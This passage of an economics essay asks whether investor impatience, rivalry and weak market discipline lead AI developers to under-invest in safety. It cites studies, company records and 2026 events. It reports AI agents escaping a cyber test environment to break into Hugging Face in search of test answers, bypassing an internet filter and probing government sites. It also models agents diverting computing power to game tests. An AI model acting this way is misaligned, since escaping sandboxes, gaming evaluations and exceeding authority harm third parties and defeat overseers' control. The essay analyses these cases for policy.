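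The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries and in states where injuries add more to a company's compensation costs. It was also weaker at companies with large government contracts, because agencies may refuse bids from firms with poor safety records.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies are also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. General scrutiny could reduce injuries even if pressure to meet a forecast that is just within reach increases them. But analysts can ask about injuries because companies must record them. They have much less information when an AI developer shortens its tests of an unreleased model.

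### Private equity in factories and nursing homes

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* that workers became safer after these buyouts, although critics often expect such owners to cut corners.

One study matched injury records to 244 listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. It compared the change in injuries at the companies' workplaces with the change at workplaces of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, yearly injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 percent relative to the comparison group. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, which makes it less likely that the drop came from companies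 hiding injuries.

A buyout may improve safety by freeing managers from quarterly forecasts. Injuries fell most at companies whose accounts had shown signs of inflated profits, that many analysts had followed, or whose big shareholders had traded often. A former executive at one buyout firm said the firm sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years while it made investments that would pay off in years four or five. Cohn and colleagues linked the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure in a 2018 draft, but in the final version they called any such conclusion speculative, because the companies where injuries fell most may have differed in other ways. Injuries fell less after buyouts that left a company with more debt.

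The opposite happened at nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 American homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. It used records from 2000 to 2017 of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. In a simple comparison of changes at these homes and others, a buyout raised deaths during the stay or the next 90 days by about 2 percent.

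However, the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide a decline in care. Gupta and colleagues used distance to correct for this, because patients tend to choose the nearest home, and how close they live to a private equity home has little to do with how ill they are. For patients who went to such a home because it was nearby, the increase in deaths was 11 percent. After a buyout, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3 percent fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

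Other research on nursing homes is less clear. Gupta and colleagues cite Huang and Bowblis, who found little sign of worse care at five Ohio chains, and Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that buyouts improved nurse staffing in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones.

Injuries and deaths may have moved in opposite directions because the companies had different kinds of owners before the buyouts. Buying out a listed company replaces shareholders who look at results every quarter, so it can lengthen the managers' horizon. Private equity can shorten that horizon when it buys a nursing home from an independent private owner. Consistent with this, Cohn and colleagues found no improvement when the target was already private, though that sample was small.

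The companies also bore different shares of the harm. Worker injuries raise a company's insurance premiums and stop production. Companies whose injuries fell further after a buyout were more likely to go public later, which is usually the most profitable way for the owner to sell. Nursing homes get about three-quarters of their revenue from the government, and patients and families find it hard to judge the care. The decline in quality came mainly from homes that relied more on Medicare money.

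Private equity firms therefore reduced a harm that cost them money and increased one that mostly did not. This suggests that the share of the loss an owner bears, λ, can matter more than the owner's horizon, though the two industries are too different for the comparison to prove it.

### Airlines short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) compared the number of accidents 35 large American airlines had each year from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins the year before. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. Rose controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes and the general improvement in safety over time. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

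The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it is unlikely to exist simply because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety. The effect was strongest at small airlines. Large ones showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely. Rose could not tell from her data whether airlines in trouble lacked the cash for safety, expected bankruptcy to protect them from claims, or cared less about their reputation.

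A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal, according to BYU, his university. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's results were above or below its goal. INSEAD Knowledge's *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety* suggests that an airline far below its goal might be safer because its managers want the company to survive and so become more cautious. The article also accepts that low margins generally go with worse safety.

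Madsen, like Caskey and Ozel, found that the danger is greatest when a target is just within reach. Rose instead measured a lasting shortage of profit. Her finding is more relevant to a weaker developer that needs its next model to stay in business than to Anthropic, which could pay its computing bills for two years from cash.

### From common accidents to a rare disaster

Even thirty years of airline data contained too few fatal accidents for a precise answer. Rose's sample had roughly 120, about one every six years for the average airline. A study comparing two equal groups needs about 2,400 accidents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12 percent difference in their accident rates. Researchers will never have that many AI catastrophes in a sample, so they have to study near misses, safety budgets and the length of tests.

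Companies also learn less from rare disasters than from ordinary injuries. A factory that cuts training may see more injuries within a year. Cohn and colleagues recount a different case at BP's Texas City refinery, where managers under intense pressure to cut costs removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets two years in a row. An explosion in 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people, and investigators found that the old valve's failure had contributed. Until then, the cut had saved money and done no visible harm. Managers whose cuts keep turning out well may make more of them, and the studies of ordinary injuries would not detect this.

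The measured effects are small compared with the gaps in the earlier examples. If spending $690 million on safety halves the risk, a 12 percent increase in risk corresponds to spending about $113 million less. In the example with a harm ten years away, the discount gap left 3.3 times as much risk as society would choose, and the unshared loss left 100 times as much.

But airlines, factories and nursing homes operate under safety rules, so the studies show only how much harm financial pressure adds despite them. AI developers mostly set their own rules, so the same pressure could do more harm. It could also do less if their staff and founders care more about preventing a catastrophe than factory managers care about preventing routine injuries.

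### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI is a useful case because it made a public promise about its safety resources. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded. It covered only the computing the company already had, spread over four years, and OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute to the work. If the effort had used the same amount each year while OpenAI's total computing doubled annually, the effort's share would have fallen from 5 percent in the first year to 0.6 percent in the fourth.

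Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount from a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

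Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever had announced his departure a few days earlier, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing got worse after the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. Another said the team had lacked computing from the start. If the shortage did get worse then, it may have been partly because the team had lost its most powerful ally, a cause that has little to do with discount rates.

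OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with the team about which safety work was useful. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising to test models under development more closely and put less emphasis on theories about future ones. OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm so they would no longer work in isolation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in the move but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. In terms of the spending rule, the leaders may have thought that long-term alignment research reduced risk by less per dollar.

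Still, a manager with a short horizon would make the same choice, because work on today's models improves products that a company can sell this year. OpenAI gave long-term safety research far less than it had led the public to expect, but the record does not show whether investors, rivals or scientific disagreement caused this.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic openly dropped this commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

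The rivalry explanation predicts that condition, because a developer far ahead of its competitors loses less by stopping. If Anthropic had changed the policy only because its investors were impatient, it would have had no reason to make an exception for times when it was ahead.

However, the timing is also consistent with a financial motive. Anthropic published its prospectus eight months later, and investors might have worried about a binding promise to stop when the company owed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. A company can also cite competitors because that sounds better than citing shareholders. It also matters who decides what counts as a significant lead. If Anthropic were clearly ahead, lacked adequate safeguards and still refused to pause, competition would be a weak justification.

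### What departing staff can show

Safety researchers have left both companies in protest. Fortune (2024) lists eight people who left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including another co-founder, John Schulman, though not all of them left for the same reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman later told the New Yorker his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety work.

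Employees of AI companies have had financial reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back former employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. While such terms applied, outsiders probably heard only some of the complaints that staff had.

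Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that on the day of Anthropic's listing, Jacob Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon had resigned from the company in September over what he saw as recklessness. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

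An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had sought a "race to the top" on safety and remained true to its vision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler never worked at Anthropic, so his remark is better evidence of the company's reputation than of how it sets its budget.

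People who resign in protest are a small and unusual group, and employees who are satisfied or have a lot of equity left to earn tend to stay. The complaints of those who leave can reveal facts that outsiders would not otherwise learn, such as the refused requests for chips, but they are less useful for explaining why executives acted as they did. Departures can also make a race worse. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought it took safety too lightly, and then created one of its strongest rivals.

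### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily stopped profitable work, so pressure for early returns does not always determine what developers do.

After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks. The company was spending about $344 million a week on computing in the first half of the year, so leaving all its machines idle for three weeks would have wasted about $1 billion. The actual waste was probably much smaller, because other training continued and Anthropic could use spare machines to serve customers. The lost progress may have cost the company more than the idle machines did.

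In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and suspended all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents in which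 agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

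The earlier formula for a company's value gives a rough idea of what OpenAI risked. Suppose it was worth $1.25 trillion, the valuation it was seeking in October, and that its yearly hazard of being overtaken rose from 20 to 25 percent for as long as it held back. At a 7 percent discount rate, the costs would be:

| Length of the delay | Loss of company value | Loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as in August | 0.2% | $2.4 billion |
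| One month | 0.4% | $5.1 billion |
| Three months | 1.2% | $15 billion |

The increase in the hazard is an assumption. The cost would be higher if customers who left during the delay never came back, and lower if rivals were also holding back, as Anthropic was for part of the summer.

The pauses contradict the strongest version of the rivalry argument, which holds that competition prevents any developer from pausing alone. They also count against the idea that developers always do what investors want, because OpenAI was about to raise money and Anthropic was preparing to go public. But a company that is raising money or going public may pause to reassure investors and regulators that it has its models under control.

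The pauses in training are weaker evidence about harms years ahead, because each one followed an incident. Another incident might have come within weeks, so even a very impatient company would have had little reason to discount it. The company could also expect to bear much of the cost, through lawsuits, lost customers and new rules. Under the spending rule, a selfish developer would take care in exactly these conditions.

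The shelved release is better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model. But customers would not want an agent that exceeds its authority, and OpenAI already had an earlier version of Astra to sell. A harder test would be a model that works well for customers and endangers only people outside the company.

In October and November, attention shifted to Anthropic. METR found unreleased models and faster progress there, which shows that developers can be cautious for a few weeks even in a very fast race.

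Nolan reported that Anthropic's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion by 28 November, nine days after the listing. Any effect of the fall on safety testing will be visible only in later releases, if at all.

### How to tell impatience from rivalry

A developer may release a model too early because it is impatient or, even if it is patient, because it has close rivals. To separate the two causes, researchers need situations in which only one of them changes.

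| What changes | If impatience causes the haste | If rivalry causes the haste |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly results or a date when staff can sell shares is near | Tests get shorter | Tests change only if a rival is also about to release |
| A rival announces a strong model | Little change | Tests get shorter |
| Every developer must delay equally | Companies still resist, because their revenue comes later | Companies accept the delay more readily |
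| Raising money becomes cheaper | More safety work | Little change |
| Safety research would pay off late but delay nothing | Companies cut it | Companies keep it, unless it uses chips they need for new models |

Anthropic's February policy fits the rivalry explanation because it ties pausing to the company's lead. So does the support of its employees and chief executive for slowing every developer at once, though a company that expects no such agreement risks little by asking for it. OpenAI's treatment of the superalignment team could fit either rivalry or impatience. An impatient company would first cut research like the team's, which was long-term and did not delay any particular release. But the research also needed the same scarce chips as new models, so a company racing its rivals might cut it too.

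Researchers could adapt Caskey and Ozel's method to AI developers by recording how many days each company spent testing each model and how much computing it used for the tests. They would compare releases just before quarterly results with those at other times, and releases just after a rival's announcement with those in quieter months. Anthropic's listing makes this easier because the company now has fixed reporting dates and a published schedule for share sales. Because each company has only a few major releases a year, the comparison would take years to produce a clear answer unless evaluators also recorded smaller updates and internal models.

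Comparing companies would also help. Meta and Alphabet compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but they can pay for AI from their advertising profits. If they tested comparable models for longer, the need to raise money would be a likely cause of the shorter testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. If all four tested for equally short periods, more likely causes would be rivalry or losses that fall on others. The companies differ in other ways too, so the most convincing comparison would be of one developer before and after it changed how it raises money.

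The effects of investors' impatience and of competition may be hard to separate, because investors prefer to fund the company that is ahead. A developer that delays a model for three months can lose customers to a rival and then have to raise its next funding round at a lower valuation. Its managers would face this financial pressure even if every investor were willing to wait ten years for a profit.

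## Whether investors, customers, insurers and courts can correct under-investment

An investor who can wait ten years for a profit also has reason to worry about a lawsuit ten years away. If a developer's carelessness will lose it customers or make it liable for damages, investors can lower the price they will pay for its shares as soon as they see the danger, and managers who own shares lose money at once. At its best, this market discipline would correct under-investment in safety without new laws.

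Suppose investors learn that a developer worth $1 trillion has a 10 percent chance of owing $500 billion in damages in ten years. The expected damages have a present value of $41 billion at a 2 percent discount rate, so the shares should fall by about 4 percent today. A $5 billion testing programme that halved the risk would add about $15 billion to the company's value after its cost. Even a manager who planned to leave in three years would want to announce it. Investors may also judge the risk more accurately than a manager who underestimates it.

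Customers can react faster than investors. A bank that lets AI agents make payments needs agents that stay within their instructions. The Los Angeles Times reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that neither had a long-term contract. Either could therefore have demanded proof of safety and left if Anthropic didn't provide it. An insurer would charge the developer a premium this year for a risk of loss in the distant future. Courts protect people who never bought anything from the company, and damages raise λ, the share of the loss that the developer bears.

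### Losses that leave nobody to pay

Share prices cannot do this for the worst outcome. In finance theory, the price of an asset is

V = E[M·Y]

where Y is what the asset pays in each possible future, M is how much a dollar in that future is worth to investors today, and E means the average over all the possibilities. M is high in a slump, when people need money most. After human extinction it is zero, as Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, because nobody is left to spend the money.

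The risk of extinction still lowers share prices, but it lowers the prices of other assets too. If everyone has a 1 percent chance of dying before next year, any asset that pays out next year loses about 1 percent of its value, whether it is a share or a government bond, so the ratio between their prices stays the same. A reckless developer's shares therefore do not become cheaper relative to a careful developer's.

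A developer's shares may rise when it under-invests in safety. Suppose two developers are each worth $1 trillion. The first skips some tests, which adds 3 percent to its expected profits and one percentage point to the chance of extinction. Its shares rise by about 2 percent and its rival's fall by 1 percent, so investors have rewarded the first developer for a decision that made everyone else worse off.

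An investor who fears that an AI company will cause human extinction cannot correct its share price by betting against it, because she would lose money if she were wrong and would not be alive to collect if she were right. Insurance against extinction would be useless for the same reason.

If a cyberattack wrecked the economy but people survived, M would be high, so investors should pay less for a company likely to collapse at such a time. Prices can in principle signal the risk of such a loss, provided investors know about it.

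### What investors seem to expect

Interest rates offer a rough check on investors' beliefs about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect AI to change the world should want to save less. If AI will make them much richer, they have little need to put money aside (the wealth effect in the Ramsey rule). If it may kill them, they may never spend their savings. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher real interest rates to attract lenders. In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

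The table shows the estimated effect on a 20-year bond that would otherwise yield 2 percent after inflation. The last column assumes that in ten years the economy starts growing by 10 percent a year, which would give a rate of 13 percent under the Ramsey rule.

| Chance that investors give the event | Yield if the event is extinction within 20 years | Yield if the event is 10% growth from year ten |
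|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 4.0% |

British inflation-linked bonds of this length yielded 2.2 percent in June 2026, so their buyers apparently did not think the chance of extinction was as high as 50 percent. But nobody knows to within half a percentage point what the yield would be without AI. We therefore cannot tell from the yield whether investors ignore AI or see a 10 percent chance of extinction, which is at the lower end of the figures AI executives have mentioned.

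Economists also disagree about whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI mostly brought new goods, such as treatments that do not exist today, people might save more to afford them. In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls almost to zero. In models of this type, the gains go to people who own risky assets, and the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. By contrast, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds that competition for wealth before AI arrives could raise one-year rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16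 percent.

Predictions range from zero to 16 percent, so a low bond yield is weak evidence about what investors believe. In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

Changes in yields may be more informative than their level. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

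In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Thirty releases of that size would have lowered that chance by almost three percentage points if nothing reversed them, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi mention other explanations for the fall in yields, such as richer households saving more, or AI improving the government's finances and so making its bonds safer. They think investors take transformative AI seriously but cannot say what investors expect from it. Because they studied releases of new models, the fall in yields does not show that investors penalise careless developers.

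### Shareholders' prices and votes

A more direct test would be an event study of accidents, comparing the change in a developer's share price just after an incident with the change in the rest of the market. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares during the incidents of July 2026.

Anthropic's listing gives some indirect evidence about whether investors can correct under-investment. In its draft prospectus, 80 of the 261 pages covered risks, including "existential risks to humanity", and investors still bought a record amount of shares. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what misbehaving models meant for the company's ability to grow. Anthropic had sought a valuation of $2 trillion and got about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Investors may have paid less partly because of the danger, but doubts about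 profits would have the same effect. The valuation's fall towards $1 trillion over the next nine days is just as hard to interpret.

Shareholders who want more caution can also propose resolutions. But the founders of Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet control most of the votes at their companies, so a safety resolution they opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. A large protest vote could embarrass managers but could not force them to spend more.

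### How prices restrain AI agents

Prices could also affect the AI systems themselves. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand their computing capacity to AI agents. An agent uses some of the capacity for the firm's work and diverts the rest to something its owner did not ask for, such as gaming a performance test. It chooses the amount diverted, b, to maximise

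m·Π(A − b) + f(b)

A is the firm's total capacity, Π is the profit from the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is the score the agent gets from the diverted capacity. The factor m is the fraction of profits that people can expect to keep, given the chance of a disaster that hits every firm.

When all agents divert more, firms have less useful AI to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable at the margin. Since the agents care partly about profit, they divert less than they would have at the old wage. Pinter calls this price discipline. It would not work on an agent that did not care about the firm's profits.

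A shared danger weakens the discipline. In the model, diversion makes the common disaster more likely, and that disaster destroys income but not the agents' test scores. As the risk rises, m falls and useful work is worth less to each agent, so agents divert even more.

The economy can then settle at very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, where a disaster destroys 99 percent of output, agents divert either about 3 percent of capacity or about 87 percent. A third equilibrium, at 35 percent, is unstable. By his formulas, the chance of disaster is about 14 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. The technology and the agents' goals are the same in both cases, but in the second each agent diverts a lot because it expects the others to do so.

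Pinter chose those numbers to show that two outcomes are possible. To get more realistic numbers, he asked four AI models, three times each, to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity, with a yearly chance of disaster between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. Two of the models' 36 scenarios gave chances of about 68 and 83 percent. AI models' guesses about the behaviour of AI agents are poor evidence, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

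In Pinter's model, firms may also buy the wrong mix of computing and oversight. Each firm's own agents barely affect the common risk, so the firm takes that risk as given and ignores the danger its extra capacity creates for others. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that catch agents only pretending to do the work. More verification does not necessarily leave people better off. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the gain.

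A small shift of spending from capacity to verification works better if all firms make it together. Firms have already balanced the two for their own profit, so a small shift barely changes useful output at first. But it reduces diversion, which lowers the risk for everyone. No firm would do this alone, because nearly all the benefit would go to others.

A tax on computing would be a cruder way to achieve the same goal and could backfire. In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare when applied to one industry and lowers it when applied to the other.

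### Customers as safety buyers

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much safety such a market would produce. In the paper's model, one company supplies the AI and several competing firms build products on it. The supplier and the firms can all pay for data and training that make accidents rarer, and the firms bear the cost of any accidents.

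Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. Under Tsoy's formulas, safety investment by five firms selling similar products can be 1.9 times the level that maximises joint profit. This assumes that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents and that the products' similarity is 0.8, where 1 means identical. Under the same assumptions, investment is 9 percent above the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is the sum of profits and customers' gains from the products. That measure leaves out harm to customers from accidents, so the excess may not be waste.

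The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety work improves every firm's product, but it earns only the fees it can negotiate with each firm. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, and the benefit to firms is proportional to the square root of the amount of safety work it does. When the firms are also investing, the provider does about a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry if they pay a flat subscription, and about an eighth if they pay by use. The firms would collectively gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its own fee.

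In this model, minimum safety standards for either the provider or the firms never reduce safety, though very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy limits his analysis to small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophes. He first assumes that the provider suffers no reputational damage or liability, although making it liable gives similar results. His model suggests that customers will get chatbots that rarely embarrass them. It gives less reason to expect enough safety work of the kind that only the developer can do, such as preventing a model from breaking out of a test.

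### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and stayed for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered some 17,600 actions and think the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

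OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave, since its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter suggests that many stayed, and some business may even have moved to OpenAI after the attack. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models in late July, so customers who cared about this had no obvious alternative. In October OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It might have grown faster without the incident, but neither customers nor investors visibly punished it.

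Courts may do more to correct under-investment. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, after an investigation his office had announced in September. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. In a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

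OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It has named two defendants, the company and the foundation that controls it. The total depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations:

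| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control over agents | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action recovered at Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each misled consumer, if there were a million | 1 million | $5 billion |

The first two totals are trivial for OpenAI, whose two-week training pause in August cost about $2.4 billion by the earlier rough estimate. The other remedies could matter more. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), to install monitoring systems and secure test environments. An order to install them would raise safety spending directly, whatever OpenAI's discount rate.

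California's complaint alleges that by the time the state sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. Many of these were not successful attacks. Customers and investors could not have reacted to incidents that OpenAI had not made public, so market discipline may not have been possible without an investigator with a subpoena.

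OpenAI's September pause followed another escape, on the 20th. According to the complaint, the company noticed it within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until people stepped in. If so, two months of bad publicity had not yet led OpenAI to make such runs stop automatically.

Courts have an easier task when a product injures its own users. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice, and British Columbia has sued over a school shooting. Those cases involve identifiable victims and serious injuries. At Hugging Face the direct harm was small, and people were alarmed by the harm similar agents might do next time, which ordinary damages don't cover because they compensate for harm that has already happened.

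### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose an incident does $10 trillion of damage and a court orders the developer to pay for all of it. A developer worth $1 trillion cannot pay that much, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof. Its shareholders lose their investment, but limited liability protects the rest of their wealth, and the victims bear at least $9 trillion of the loss.

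A company that could not pay the full damages for a harm has less reason to spend on preventing it. In the earlier example with a $10 trillion harm ten years away, society would spend $6.7 billion on safety. A developer that discounts at 2 percent, like society, but can lose at most $1 trillion would spend $4.4 billion and leave ten times as much risk as society would. Doubling the damages would not change this, because the company already expects to lose everything if the harm occurs. This also limits how far courts could offset discounting by raising awards.

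A judgment-proof company may even choose the more dangerous of two designs. Suppose the company can lose at most $1 trillion. The first design has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the second has a 0.5 percent chance of causing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second. But the company's own expected loss is $10 billion for the first and $5 billion for the second, so it would pick the second.

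Victims would probably recover much less than $1 trillion, because the company's market value would collapse along with its business. Anthropic's reserves and listing money come to about $237 billion, and it has committed to pay suppliers about $895 billion. If suppliers claimed the full amount alongside victims who were owed $10 trillion, everyone would get just over two cents on the dollar. (Suppliers could resell some of the computing, which would leave slightly more for the victims.)

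### Taxes, tests and what developers believe

A government could instead tax risky products in advance, or tax the harm when it occurs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that both approaches have problems when developers are more optimistic than the public, and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic each developer is.

Suppose the public is right that a product has a 10 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. One developer thinks the chance is 5 percent and expects to pay $500 million. Another thinks it is 1 percent and expects to pay $100 million. Doubling the tax on harm would give the first developer the right incentive, but the second would need the tax multiplied by ten. A regulator who cannot tell them apart has to set one rate for both, which will be wrong for at least one.

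They propose instead that, if the possible harm is uncertain enough, the regulator first limit the product to a small group of users, then use the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. This works whatever the developer believes. Some developers already do something similar by choice. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

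But a developer left to itself will test too rarely. In the model, it holds a trial only if

χσ² ≥ B

Here σ² measures the uncertain harm, χ is the weight of the part that falls on the developer and B is the benefit a user gets from the product. The public would want a trial whenever

(N + χ)σ² ≥ B

where N is the number of households. Since N is large compared with χ, there is a wide range of products that the public would want tested first and the developer would release at once.

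Limited liability strengthens the case for tests. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, if a tax can never exceed the developer's sales revenue, taxing harm after it happens fails both during the trial period and later. A tax paid in advance can still lead to the right decision about the full release, but not about the trial. Testing and approval still work in both periods.

The main weakness for AI is the assumption that harm grows with the number of users, so that a small trial can do only a little damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, before the most capable model involved had any customers. A regulator who limited the number of users would not have prevented the attack.

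### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way for courts to hold developers liable for risking harms too large for any company to pay for. When a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger disaster, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

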